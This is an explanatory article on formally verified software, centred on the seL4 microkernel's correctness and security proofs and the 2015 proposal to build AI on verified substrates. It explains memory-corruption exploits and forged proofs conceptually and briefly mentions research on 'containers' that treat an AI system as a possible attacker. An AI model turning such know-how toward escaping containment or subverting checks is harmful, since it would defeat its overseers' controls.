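# Formally verified software as a security foundation for autonomous systems

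## The 2015 proposal and the ideas it rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with a computer checking each step, to show that a program or design satisfies a stated property. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) proposed it as a foundation for AI. They wrote that it should be possible to build AI systems "on top of verified substrates", meaning that the operating system and other basic software underneath the AI would have their own proofs. One of their two examples was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code does only what a mathematical description of it allows. The other was HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which used formal methods to harden unmanned vehicles against cyber-attack.

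Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their document accompanied an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. By September 2026 the letter had 11,251 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, according to the counter on its page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signature count is poor evidence of support for verified kernels in particular, because the letter is a general call for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and verified software fills only a few paragraphs of the accompanying document, which also covers labour markets, liability law and autonomous weapons.

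Russell and colleagues sort the technical work under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, which they summarise as "Did I build the system right?" Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?", because a system can meet its formal requirements and still behave in ways nobody wanted. Security is the prevention of deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties. Control concerns what people can still do once a running system turns out to be wrong. A proof about an operating system bears directly on verification and security, but its relevance to validity and control is much less obvious.

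### Kernels, compilers and memory errors

A processor runs code in at least two modes. In user mode, a program can reach only the memory and devices that the operating system has granted it, while code in kernel mode has unrestricted access to the whole machine. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in kernel mode, and it controls what every other program may do. Heiser, a developer of seL4 and an advocate for it, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of source code in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2020) and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel such as seL4 has roughly ten thousand lines. It keeps only a few basic mechanisms in kernel mode and leaves file storage, networking and device drivers to ordinary isolated programs. The difference in size matters because people can attempt a complete proof about ten thousand lines.

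The bugs most useful to an attacker are often memory errors. Suppose a C program reserves 64 bytes for a name that arrives over a network, and copies the name in without checking its length. If the name is 200 bytes long, the last 136 overwrite whatever is next in memory. That may include the return address, which is where the processor jumps when the current function ends. An attacker who chooses the bytes can then choose the address, and so the code that runs next. This gives the attacker the program's privileges if the bug is in a user-mode program, or control of the whole machine if it is in the kernel.

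This is a buffer overflow. The NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) also includes "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back, in its definition of memory-safety errors. According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025), a joint report by the US agencies NSA and CISA attributed two-thirds of the catalogued vulnerabilities in Apple's iOS 12 to memory safety, and cited Google data in which three-quarters of the exploits seen in real attacks used such flaws.

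CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends an alternative to proof, which is to use programming languages that rule out most of these errors by design. But some attacks don't need a memory error. Russell and colleagues name two bugs of 2014, Heartbleed and the "Bash" bug, as the type of flaw that better foundations could reduce. Heartbleed was a memory error that let outsiders read a server's memory past the end of a message. In the Bash bug, which was not a memory error, the program ran commands that someone had appended to text it should only have stored. Ruling out that kind of mistake takes a specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, and some assurance that the code keeps to it.

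Even then, the assurance may apply only to the source code. The processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. Compilers are large programs with bugs, so they can turn a flawless C kernel into faulty machine code. Heiser also recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration that a malicious compiler could plant a back door in every operating system it compiles and copy the malicious code into later versions of itself.

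The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. Verification reduces what people must take on trust but never eliminates it. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, described a chain of proofs from a program's requirements down to the design of the processor. The proofs replaced trust in the compiler, the runtime software and the processor's logic. People still had to trust the tool that turned the circuit design into a working chip, the external memory, and the formal requirements.

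### Testing and proof

Binary search is the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, low and high, looks at the entry halfway between them, and discards the half that cannot contain the target. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) showed that the formula programmers used for the halfway point, mid = (low + high) / 2, is wrong.

In Java such numbers cannot exceed 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). If a list has 1.5 billion entries and the target is in the upper half, then after one step low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum exceeds the limit, wraps round to a negative number, and sends the program to position −1,022,483,648. Java then stops with an error, while in C the program reads outside the list, with unpredictable results. The failure occurs only with lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s, so no test found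 it. The line was in Java's standard library for about nine years. It also remained for two decades in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, although Bentley had tested the program and proved it correct.

The property to prove is that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the computed mid lies between low and high. About 2⁶¹ pairs of numbers meet that condition, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 73 years to check them all. A proof can cover every pair at once if the line is rewritten as mid = low + (high − low) / 2. Because low is at least zero, high − low lies between 0 and high, so the subtraction stays in range. Adding half of that difference to low gives a result between low and high, so the addition stays in range too. The same argument fails for the original line because low + high can exceed 2³¹ − 1.

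According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Bentley's proof missed the error because the midpoint formula is safe for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but not for a computer's integers. Bloch concluded that programmers must test their programs as well as prove them correct. His own experience gave some support for this, because a reader pointed out in 2008 that the C standard did not guarantee the result of one of his repairs.

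A proof assistant removes part of this danger. It is a program, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which people write proofs and a small trusted core checks every step against the rules of the logic. The core rejects any proof that depends on an unstated assumption. In Bentley's case, the author would have had to state which kind of integer he meant. The core is itself software and could contain an error, but Heiser considers this the least worrying of seL4's assumptions because Isabelle's core is small and has already checked a great many proofs.

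Events in 2026 make that look a little too optimistic, at least for proofs from untrusted sources. In July Lean (2026) published a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get the trusted core to accept a proof of any statement. Openwall (2026) reported that someone had used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that an independent checker had also accepted the result. The forged proof exploited a different bug in the checker. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another false proof, which relied on an option that lets Lean accept the output of compiled code. The compiled code and the logical definition disagreed about one operation on text, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. Trail of Bits did not class this as a fault in the core, because the option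 adds the compiler to the trusted computing base and Lean lists it as an extra assumption.

None of these bugs affects seL4's proofs, which use Isabelle, though Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle too. A long record of honest proofs is decent evidence that a core will not accept a false theorem by chance, but weaker evidence that it will withstand a deliberate attack.

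### What a theorem about an agent covers

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem for an AI agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. They point out that an agent with such a theorem can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, so the theorem no longer applies, or the agent may satisfy ψ but ψ may be the wrong requirement. Both problems can also occur together, if pursuing ψ is harmless while φ holds but harmful when φ is false.

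Bentley's program is a case of a false φ, since his proof assumed that integers could be arbitrarily large. In a recent case closer to security, AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent put the program through 105 million test runs in April 2026. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends.

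The overflow was the same kind of mistake as Bentley's, but in the runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. When n is the largest value a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read an enormous file into a 23-byte space. A 156-byte archive could trigger this. Both bugs lay outside the theorem, which suggests that proof worked where people had applied it, but an attacker can also exploit bugs in the unproved code.

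Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement ψ with an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. If someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would only prove that it does this. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

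No further proof can settle whether ψ is right, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definitions. As one partial remedy, Heiser recommends proving simpler properties of the specification itself, such as that it never lets one program alter another's data without permission. People can then inspect the short property instead of the long specification. This works for a kernel, whose duties are narrow enough to write down. It is harder to see what the short property would be for a household robot, let alone for an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language.

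### Components and learning

Russell and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim than the one about substrates. They say engineers should be able to verify the designs of AI systems themselves, particularly where guarantees about separate components can be combined into a guarantee about the whole system. Suppose a drone has a position estimator with the theorem "if the satellite signal is genuine, the estimate is within two metres", and a route planner with the theorem "if the estimate is within two metres, the drone stays inside its permitted area". The conclusion of the first theorem is the assumption of the second, so together they show that the drone stays inside its permitted area if the signal is genuine. The theorems can be combined this way only if no other program can alter the estimate on its way to the planner. A verified kernel is useful here because kernels are responsible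 for keeping programs out of each other's memory.

If a neural network replaces the planner, the theorems about the estimator and the kernel still hold. But unless someone can prove a theorem about the network to connect them to, the chain of proofs ends at an accurate position estimate.

The 2015 document acknowledges that robots are harder to verify than traditional software. Designers know how the machine running traditional software behaves, but they know only part of a robot's surroundings. As one way around this, the document suggests proving that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Verification becomes harder still when designers deal with their incomplete knowledge by letting the system learn. Proving that a training program correctly implements its learning algorithm is an ordinary software problem, but the proof does not show what the algorithm will learn.

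Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, called probably approximately correct, that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. Russell and colleagues object that these results mostly assume unrealistically simple settings, and that even there they need prohibitively large samples. In the simplest textbook version, the learner picks from a finite set of H possible rules, one of which is perfect, and (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples suffice. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings, so for an error rate of one in a thousand the formula gives about 22 billion examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, so the large number mainly reflects the weakness of the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the training data, which limits its use for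 security because an attacker can choose cases from outside that source.

The document's long-term agenda adds the problem of self-modifying systems, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from verifying an equally powerful successor in the obvious way. The agenda also includes research on "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour nobody has managed to make safe, which means treating the AI itself as a possible attacker.

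Four years later Kumar judged that verifying "complex but well-specified computer systems" was feasible, assuming correct hardware, and called the verification of learned systems a nascent area. *Expert Survey* (2025) still listed the formal verification of AI models among its candidate research priorities. Unlike an operating-system kernel, a trained network is generally not well specified, yet in an autonomous vehicle the network runs on top of the kernel. If engineers have proved the lower layers correct, what can they conclude about the network?

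## How the seL4 kernel works and how its code was proved correct

In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, and the University of New South Wales completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel matches its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote in *seL4* that, as far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. The goal dates back at least to the late 1970s, when Ford Aerospace's Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) followed the design method of a project that never completed any substantial proofs about its code.

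### Why the kernel is small

The 2009 version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The Linux kernel is more than 2,000 times as large. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If specification size grows in proportion to code size, proving the Linux kernel correct would take more than four million times as much work as proving seL4 correct.

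Dividing a program into modules can reduce the effort of proving it correct. If a proof about a specification of size n takes n² effort, then proofs for k separate modules of size n/k take k(n/k)², or n²/k. Heiser considers this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Modularity also helps little inside a microkernel, where the few remaining functions depend heavily on one another.

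The developers kept in seL4 only what user-mode programs could not do. The kernel's only driver is for the timer, whose regular ticks let it share out processor time. A network driver runs as an ordinary program, so a fault in it can damage only what the driver has permission to reach. Applications that rely on the driver must still trust it, because moving it out of the kernel doesn't make it correct. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because developers must build nearly every useful service on top of it.

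### Threads, endpoints and capabilities

A thread is a single running sequence of instructions. For each thread, the kernel keeps a thread control block, which records its saved registers, its priority and whether it is running or waiting. Each thread runs in an address space, the memory it can reach. Page tables define the address space, and the processor uses them to translate every address in a program into a location in physical memory. If no entry in the tables leads to a location, the program cannot read or overwrite it.

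Threads exchange messages through endpoints. An endpoint holds a queue of threads waiting to send or receive, not the messages themselves. The kernel copies each message directly from sender to receiver once both are ready. In an example from seL4's tutorial, n threads are waiting for messages and n + 1 threads each send one. The first n messages arrive, and the last sender joins a queue. A sender can avoid waiting by making a polling call, which succeeds only if a receiver is already there.

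A notification is simpler, because it delivers a signal without a message. It has one word of memory, and each signal is a pattern of bits that the kernel combines with that word using a logical "or". If signals 01 and 10 arrive before a driver checks the notification, the driver reads 11, which shows that both events happened but not how many times.

A program can use these objects only through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The kernel stores capabilities in its own memory, in a table for each program, and the program refers to them by their position in the table.

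Take the drone from the previous section, in which a position estimator supplies a route planner. The designer creates an endpoint, gives the estimator a capability to send on it and gives the planner a capability to receive. The camera software gets neither. When the estimator sends a position, the following happens:

1. The estimator makes a system call, which switches the processor to kernel mode, and passes the number of a slot in its table, say 5.
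2. The kernel looks up slot 5 in the estimator's own table. If the slot is empty, the call fails.
3. The kernel checks that the capability in the slot refers to an endpoint and includes the right to send.
4. The kernel delivers the message, or makes the estimator wait if the planner is not ready.

An attacker who takes over the camera software can try any number, but the kernel will look it up in the camera software's table, which holds no capability for the endpoint. The kernel also marks each message with a badge, a number fixed in the sender's capability. If several programs may write to the planner, the planner can tell them apart by their badges, and none can forge another's.

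*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that seL4 had six system calls at the time. Five required a capability, and the sixth only let another thread run. Programs also request kernel services by sending messages through capabilities. To suspend a thread, for example, a program needs a capability to that thread's control block.

Mainstream operating systems mostly use access-control lists, which record who may use each object. Heiser argues that this leaves them open to "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks a privileged service into misusing its authority. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to a billing file, and a user without that permission tells the compiler to write its output there. The system checks the compiler's permission and lets it overwrite the file. With capabilities, the user would have to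 give the compiler a capability to the output file, and this user has none for the billing file.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels of detail. The most general is the abstract specification, about 4,900 lines in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It uses simple mathematical objects such as sets, lists and functions to define the effect of every system call, but not how the kernel achieves it. Where several outcomes are acceptable, it permits all of them. For example, when the kernel chooses the next thread to run, the specification permits any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing.

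The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. In it, the kernel chooses the next thread by searching through queues, one for each priority, from the highest priority down. A tool generated this specification from a prototype kernel in Haskell, a programming language whose programs resemble mathematical functions. The prototype could run before the C kernel existed. The developers connected it to a simulated processor and ran real user programs on it, including part of an embedded operating system called Iguana.

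The seL4 developers rewrote the Haskell kernel by hand in C because the Haskell version needs supporting software much larger than the kernel itself. That software includes a garbage collector, which pauses the program to reclaim memory and so does not suit machines with strict deadlines. Using C also gave the developers more control over the kernel's speed.

To prove anything about the C code, the team had to translate it into Isabelle and define exactly what each statement does. Their definition models memory at the processor's level, as a function from addresses to bytes, and specifies how C stores numbers and records in those bytes. An error in this step would have meant proving a theorem about a different program. The translation from Haskell into Isabelle carried no such risk, because the final theorem relates the C code to the resulting Isabelle text and does not involve the original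 Haskell.

### Refinement, simulation and invariants

Refinement connects the three levels. Treat each description as a machine that moves from state to state, and call a possible sequence of states a behaviour. If B(M) is the set of behaviours of machine M, judged by what user programs can observe, then machine C refines machine A when

B(C) ⊆ B(A).

So the C code may do less than the specification permits, but never anything else.

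A kernel can run indefinitely, and nobody can compare all its behaviours one by one. Forward simulation reduces the problem to single steps. The team defined a relation R between detailed states s and abstract states σ, where R(s, σ) means that σ is a correct abstract picture of s. They then had to prove, for every operation:

if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed machine can step from s to s′, then the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

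If the two machines start in related states, their states are still related after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Related states look the same to user programs, so every behaviour of the detailed machine is also a behaviour of the abstract one.

The simulation step usually cannot be proved for every imaginable state. If some list in memory were already corrupt, for example, the code would do something that the specification does not permit. So the team also used Hoare triples to prove invariants, which are properties of every state the kernel can reach. A triple {P} f {Q} means that if P holds before the operation f, Q holds afterwards. To show that I is an invariant, one proves that it holds at the start and that {I} f {I} is true for every operation f. The simulation proof can then ignore states in which I is false.

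Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, and this work took about 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof. One reason is that they had to show that every kernel operation preserves each invariant, including operations that should not affect the data structure the invariant describes.

Between system calls, the model lets user programs make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable one. Because refinement is transitive, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

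### Following one message

The abstract definition of sending a message is short enough to read in full in General Dynamics C4 Systems' *IPC* (2014), a file of the specification. Its main cases are these:

| State of the endpoint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Threads are waiting to receive | The kernel takes the first one off the queue, copies the message to it and lets it run |
| No receiver, and the sender will wait | The kernel marks the sender as blocked and puts it at the end of the queue |
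| No receiver, and the sender will not wait | Nothing changes |
| Marked as receiving, but the queue is empty | Failure |

The simulation proof must show that the last case cannot occur, because an abstract operation that fails has no resulting state for the real kernel to match. This requires the invariant that an endpoint marked as receiving always has at least one thread in its queue. The specification preserves this invariant by marking the endpoint as idle whenever the last receiver leaves. The abstract operation also fails if a thread in the receiving queue is not waiting to receive, and ruling that out requires another invariant.

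General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Endpoints* (2014) takes the executable level directly from the Haskell source. At this level, the endpoint's queue is still a list and the cases are much the same, but waking the receiver is more complicated. In the abstract specification, the kernel changes the planner's state to "running", which puts it in the set of threads that may run next. The executable kernel finds threads through its priority queues, so it must also put the planner in the right queue or switch to it at once. The same information is now in two places, and the team had to prove that the two always agree.

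The C version of the function is sendIPC, in endpoint.c. C has no built-in lists, so the endpoint holds the addresses of the first and last waiting threads, and each thread control block holds the addresses of its neighbours. The relation R for this step requires that following the addresses from first to last gives exactly the list in the executable specification. The relation depends on further invariants, for example that the chain has no loops and that each backward link matches a forward one.

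If the planner is the only thread waiting when the estimator sends a position, the specification's endpoint goes from "receiving, with the list [planner]" to "idle". The C function copies the message, clears the two addresses and changes the endpoint's mark from "receiving" to "idle", so the states match again. If the programmer had forgotten to change the mark, the C endpoint would be "receiving" with no first thread, while the specification's endpoint would be idle. R would be false and the proof would fail at that step. In an unverified kernel, the next sender could then cause the kernel to treat address zero as a thread and crash the machine.

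In a reply on the project's mailing list, Adrian (2016) suggested a trivial test for the case with no receiver, which is to send on a new endpoint and check that it enters the sending state. This tests one message in one situation, whereas the simulation proof covers queues of every length, whatever other threads have done before.

### Design choices that made the proof possible

Concurrent programs are much harder to prove correct than sequential ones. Suppose the kernel performs steps A, X and B, and B relies on something A set up. If another thread can enter the kernel during X, the proof must show that nothing this thread might do can undo what A set up. The developers avoided most of this difficulty by having the kernel handle one event at a time, on one processor core, with interrupts mostly switched off.

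Some operations, such as deleting a large object, take too long to run without interruption, because hardware would have to wait for the kernel to finish. The kernel therefore checks for pending interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it records its progress in its own memory, leaves the operation and handles the interrupt. It then restarts the original call from the beginning, including all the checks, so the proof doesn't need to cover calls that resume halfway through.

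Most calls also have two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, then carries out the operation. The operation can no longer fail by that point, so neither the programmers nor the provers had to consider how to undo a half-completed one.

The kernel leaves memory allocation to user programs. At start-up it gives capabilities for all free memory, which seL4 calls untyped memory, to the first user program. A program that wants a new thread must give up some of its untyped memory, which the kernel converts into a thread control block. The kernel therefore has no memory pool of its own that a hostile program could exhaust. The team had to prove that this conversion is correct, for example that new objects never overlap old ones, but not that user programs allocate memory sensibly.

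The hard part is reusing memory, because a leftover reference to a deleted object would be a use-after-free error. The kernel keeps a tree that records which capability was derived from which. Before it reuses a region, it checks whether the region's untyped capability has any descendants, which takes a single comparison. This check is enough because certain invariants hold across the whole system. The argument is roughly that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and if the object is inside the region, that capability must be a descendant of the region's untyped capability. So if there are no descendants, no object in the region is in use. A further invariant makes references traceable in both directions, so nothing elsewhere can still refer to an unused object.

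The programmers also gave up parts of C. They could not take the address of a local variable, because the proof treats local variables as separate from the rest of memory. They could not call functions through pointers, use "goto", or let one case of a "switch" fall through to the next. The way compilers handle values packed into a few bits is unpredictable, so the team wrote a tool that generated the C code for these values and a proof that the code was correct.

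Despite these restrictions, seL4 sends messages almost as fast as a comparable kernel that uses hand-written assembly code for the task. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message in seL4, against 206 in the other kernel on the same hardware. In an attempt at UCLA in the 1970s, the simplifications that verification required had made the kernel ten times slower. The 2009 comparison slightly favoured seL4 because its optimised C code for sending messages was not yet part of the verified kernel. By 2014 the team had proved that this code gives the same results as the ordinary code.

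### Errors the proof excludes

If the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work as the 2009 proof assumes, the theorem rules out several kinds of error in the kernel:

- **Memory errors.** The kernel never writes past the end of a buffer, follows a null or misaligned pointer, or uses an object after its deletion. The common attacks that rely on these errors to take over a program's flow of control therefore fail too.
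- **Crashes and undefined behaviour.** No sequence of system calls can make the kernel stop, and it never executes a C statement whose result the C standard leaves open, apart from a few that the team's model of C deliberately defines.
- **Infinite loops.** Every system call finishes and returns to user mode.
- **Faulty argument checks.** A program cannot subvert the kernel with malformed or unexpected arguments.
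- **Any other departure from the specification.** This includes logical mistakes, such as delivering a message to the wrong thread.

The memory-safe languages that CISA recommends would prevent much of the first group, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that such languages could partly cover their simplest invariants. A memory-safe language would not stop a kernel from looping forever or sending a message to the wrong place.

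### What the team found

Student projects that used the kernel, and work on a version for Intel-type processors, exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification had properly begun. The proof then uncovered another 144, nine times as many and about 17 for every thousand lines of code. Heiser cites a usual rule of thumb of one to three per thousand lines, but the figures aren't really comparable, because seL4 was new code with few users and many of its bugs would have come to light in time.

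Most of the bugs were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update after a change. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active. The code handled this correctly almost everywhere, but in one place it tested for zero. Many of these small slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The team had found the deeper errors earlier, in the proof connecting the two specifications. That stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these corrected algorithms or design, and the rest only made the proof easier. Typical errors were missing checks on input from user programs and side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation. The team later found no flawed algorithms in the C code, presumably because the programmers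 had worked from a design that was already verified.

### What "correct" means here

Here "correct" means only that the code matches the specification, so the proof succeeds even if both lack the same security check. The abstract specification also leaves much open. Its rule for choosing the next thread always permits the idle thread, so a kernel that chose it every time and never ran any program would satisfy the rule. The executable specification, which the C code also refines, rules this out by requiring a search by priority. Anyone who relies on the theorem needs to know which of the two specifications contains the property they care about.

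Klein and colleagues cite the specification's small size and simplicity in response to the objection that they have merely moved the bugs into it. Written in the same notation, the specification is a third as long as the C code, and it is easier to reason about because it uses sets and lists instead of pointers. Running real programs on the Haskell prototype let the designers notice unwanted behaviour. The proof was a further check, because whenever two levels did not match, someone had to decide which was wrong, and often it was the specification.

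The correctness proof does not show that the specification is what users need. Heiser's partial remedy is to prove simpler properties of the specification itself. Refinement means this takes much less work, because any property of the abstract specification that a Hoare triple can express also holds for the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving security properties at the abstract level reduced the effort at least tenfold. They mainly targeted integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn data without authority.

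## What seL4's security proofs guarantee and what they assume

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proved that seL4's specification lets a program change only the data it has the authority to change. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) added a theorem about what information a program can obtain.

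### Authority confinement and integrity

A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so Sewell and colleagues state their theorems in terms of a simpler policy. The designer gives each component a label and lists triples (x, a, y), meaning that x may have authority a over y. Call this list P, and let auth(s) be the authority that exists when the kernel is in state s. Most of this authority comes from capabilities, but some comes from page tables and from threads waiting to finish sending a message, because the kernel completes the transfer without rechecking their capabilities.

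Let A be the drone's position estimator and B its route planner. A may send on an endpoint E, and B may receive from it. P then contains (A, Send, E) and (B, Receive, E), and each component has full authority over itself. P also needs (A, Reset, E) and (B, Reset, E), because the holder of any capability to an endpoint can sometimes cause it to reset.

Authority confinement is the theorem that no kernel call takes the system outside its policy:

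if auth(s) ⊆ P and a kernel call leads from s to s′, then auth(s′) ⊆ P.

A can therefore never obtain (A, Write, B), whatever calls it makes and in whatever order. The theorem holds only if the policy is well formed for the running component. That component must not have complete control over another. Its endpoint capability may include the Grant right, which lets a sender pass capabilities along with a message, only if sender and receiver share a label. If A's capability to E included Grant, A and B would count as one component, and the theorems would not protect B from A.

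Integrity limits what a component can change:

if auth(s) ⊆ P and x makes a kernel call that leads from s to s′, then every difference between s and s′ is one that P permits x to make.

In the example, A can change only the following:

- anything with A's own label, including its memory, threads and capabilities
- the queue of threads waiting at E
- B's registers and message buffer, but only if B is waiting on E and the message transfer completes, after which B starts running again
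- the state of E through a reset, which evicts waiting threads, including B

A cannot modify B's code, its capabilities or the rest of its memory, but A chooses what the message contains. An attacker who has taken over the estimator can therefore send the planner a false position without violating the integrity theorem.

The theorem is most useful for components too large to verify. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a switch that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. Its router is an entire Linux system, and the theorem limits what the router can change, even if no one has examined the Linux code. The small program that starts and stops the router needs access to both networks, so the policy is not well formed for that program. The theorem therefore does not apply while the program runs, and someone has to prove the program correct separately.

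According to an article from RISC-V, the organisation behind an open processor design, integrity also keeps each program's memory available to it, because no other program can interfere with that memory without authority. The article adds that the integrity proof limits which memory a program can read, but that this is not enough to keep secrets.

### Noninterference

In the example, A cannot read B's memory, but A's message goes through only when B is ready to receive, so B could leak information to A by choosing when to receive. Murray and colleagues therefore had to forbid endpoints like E between components that must not leak to each other. To bring the example under the confidentiality theorem, the designer would replace E with a notification, which A can signal without waiting. A would write its position estimates to a page of its own memory that B can read but not change.

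The theorem applies to domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in a fixed rotation with fixed time slices. Write u ⇝ v if the policy allows information to flow from u to v. Here A ⇝ B holds and B ⇝ A does not. Write s ∼ᵤ t if states s and t look the same to domain u. Suppose domain p runs for one step, which takes s to s′ and t to t′, and that the rotation is at the same point in both states. Noninterference then requires, in slightly simplified form:

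if s ∼ᵤ t, and if s ∼ₚ t also holds whenever p ⇝ u, then s′ ∼ᵤ t′.

Suppose s and t differ only in the destination that B has stored, so they look the same to A. If B runs next, the condition still applies, because B ⇝ A is false and the states therefore don't have to look the same to B. So A cannot tell the resulting states apart. If A runs next, it starts from the same visible state in both cases and does the same thing. Repeating this argument shows that nothing A observes depends on the destination. If the states differ in A's position estimate instead, A's next step may make them look different to B, as the policy allows.

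The property is called intransitive because permission does not pass along a chain. Suppose B may also send to a radio C. The policy then includes A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C but not A ⇝ C, so A's information can reach C only through B. The designer can therefore make B encrypt or remove that information before sending anything to C.

Murray and colleagues assume that every program is malicious, cooperates with the others, and knows the whole system's code and configuration. Even then, A can learn its own data and the fixed rotation but nothing about B's private state, even if B tries to reveal it, as long as the model includes every channel.

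Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. The earlier specification let the kernel run any thread that was ready. A kernel that picked threads according to a secret would refine this specification, but other programs could infer the secret from the choice of thread. Murray and colleagues therefore used a form of noninterference that refinement preserves. Under it, the specification cannot leave open any choice whose outcome could reveal a secret, which is one reason for the fixed rotation.

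The proof revealed no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, but it identified features that designers must not use across domains. These include well-known ones, such as waiting endpoints, and less obvious ones, such as deleting a capability in a way that another domain can notice. Domains also may not receive device interrupts, so a driver has to keep checking its device for new data.

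Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a gap that matters to anyone who wants to prove B itself correct. Such a proof must be able to assume, for instance, that when B's call to receive a signal returns, B has the signal and nothing else it can see has changed unexpectedly. seL4's manual describes this behaviour in English, but nobody had proved that the abstract specification implies it. Calls that wait are the hard case, because other programs can enter the kernel any number of times before such a call returns. In 2026 Sison reported that proofs for a few cases were almost complete.

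### What the proofs take on trust

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. The 2013 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but later proofs about the machine code removed the need for that assumption on some processors. If any remaining assumption is false, an attack could succeed without contradicting any theorem.

The kernel has about 340 lines of hand-written **assembly code** on Arm, mainly to enter and leave the kernel. If this code failed to replace one of B's registers when switching to A, A could read whatever B had left there. A worse mistake would be returning to a user program with the processor still in kernel mode, because that program would then control the machine.

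About 1,200 lines of **boot code** prepare the kernel's first state. The refinement and security proofs cover each step from one state to the next, so they depend on this first state being correct. If the boot code listed part of the kernel's own memory as free, the first user program could give that memory to A, which could then overwrite the kernel. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to the executable specification. The security theorems also assume that the initial capabilities match the policy. A separate user-level program can set up these capabilities from a written description, and that program has its own proof on 32-bit Arm.

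Address translation depends on a small table in the processor called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB, which stores recent results from the page tables. If the kernel takes a page of memory from one program and gives it to another but fails to clear the old TLB entry, the first program can still read and write the page. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the problem of extending the proofs to cover the TLB as so far unsolved. The proofs' treatment of the kernel's own memory accesses, which also go through address translation, has a related weakness. The developers proved the conditions under which these accesses behave normally, but no proof checker can confirm that the developers thought of every condition.

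**Caches** hold copies of recently used memory, and the proofs assume that they have no effect on what the kernel does. This assumption has failed in practice. The release notes for seL4 version 13.0.0 (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2024, *seL4/seL4*) report that on some Arm processors the kernel cleared memory without ensuring that the zeros reached the memory chips, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The bug had existed since version 4.0.0. The developers rated it hard to exploit because systems that need confidentiality already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries.

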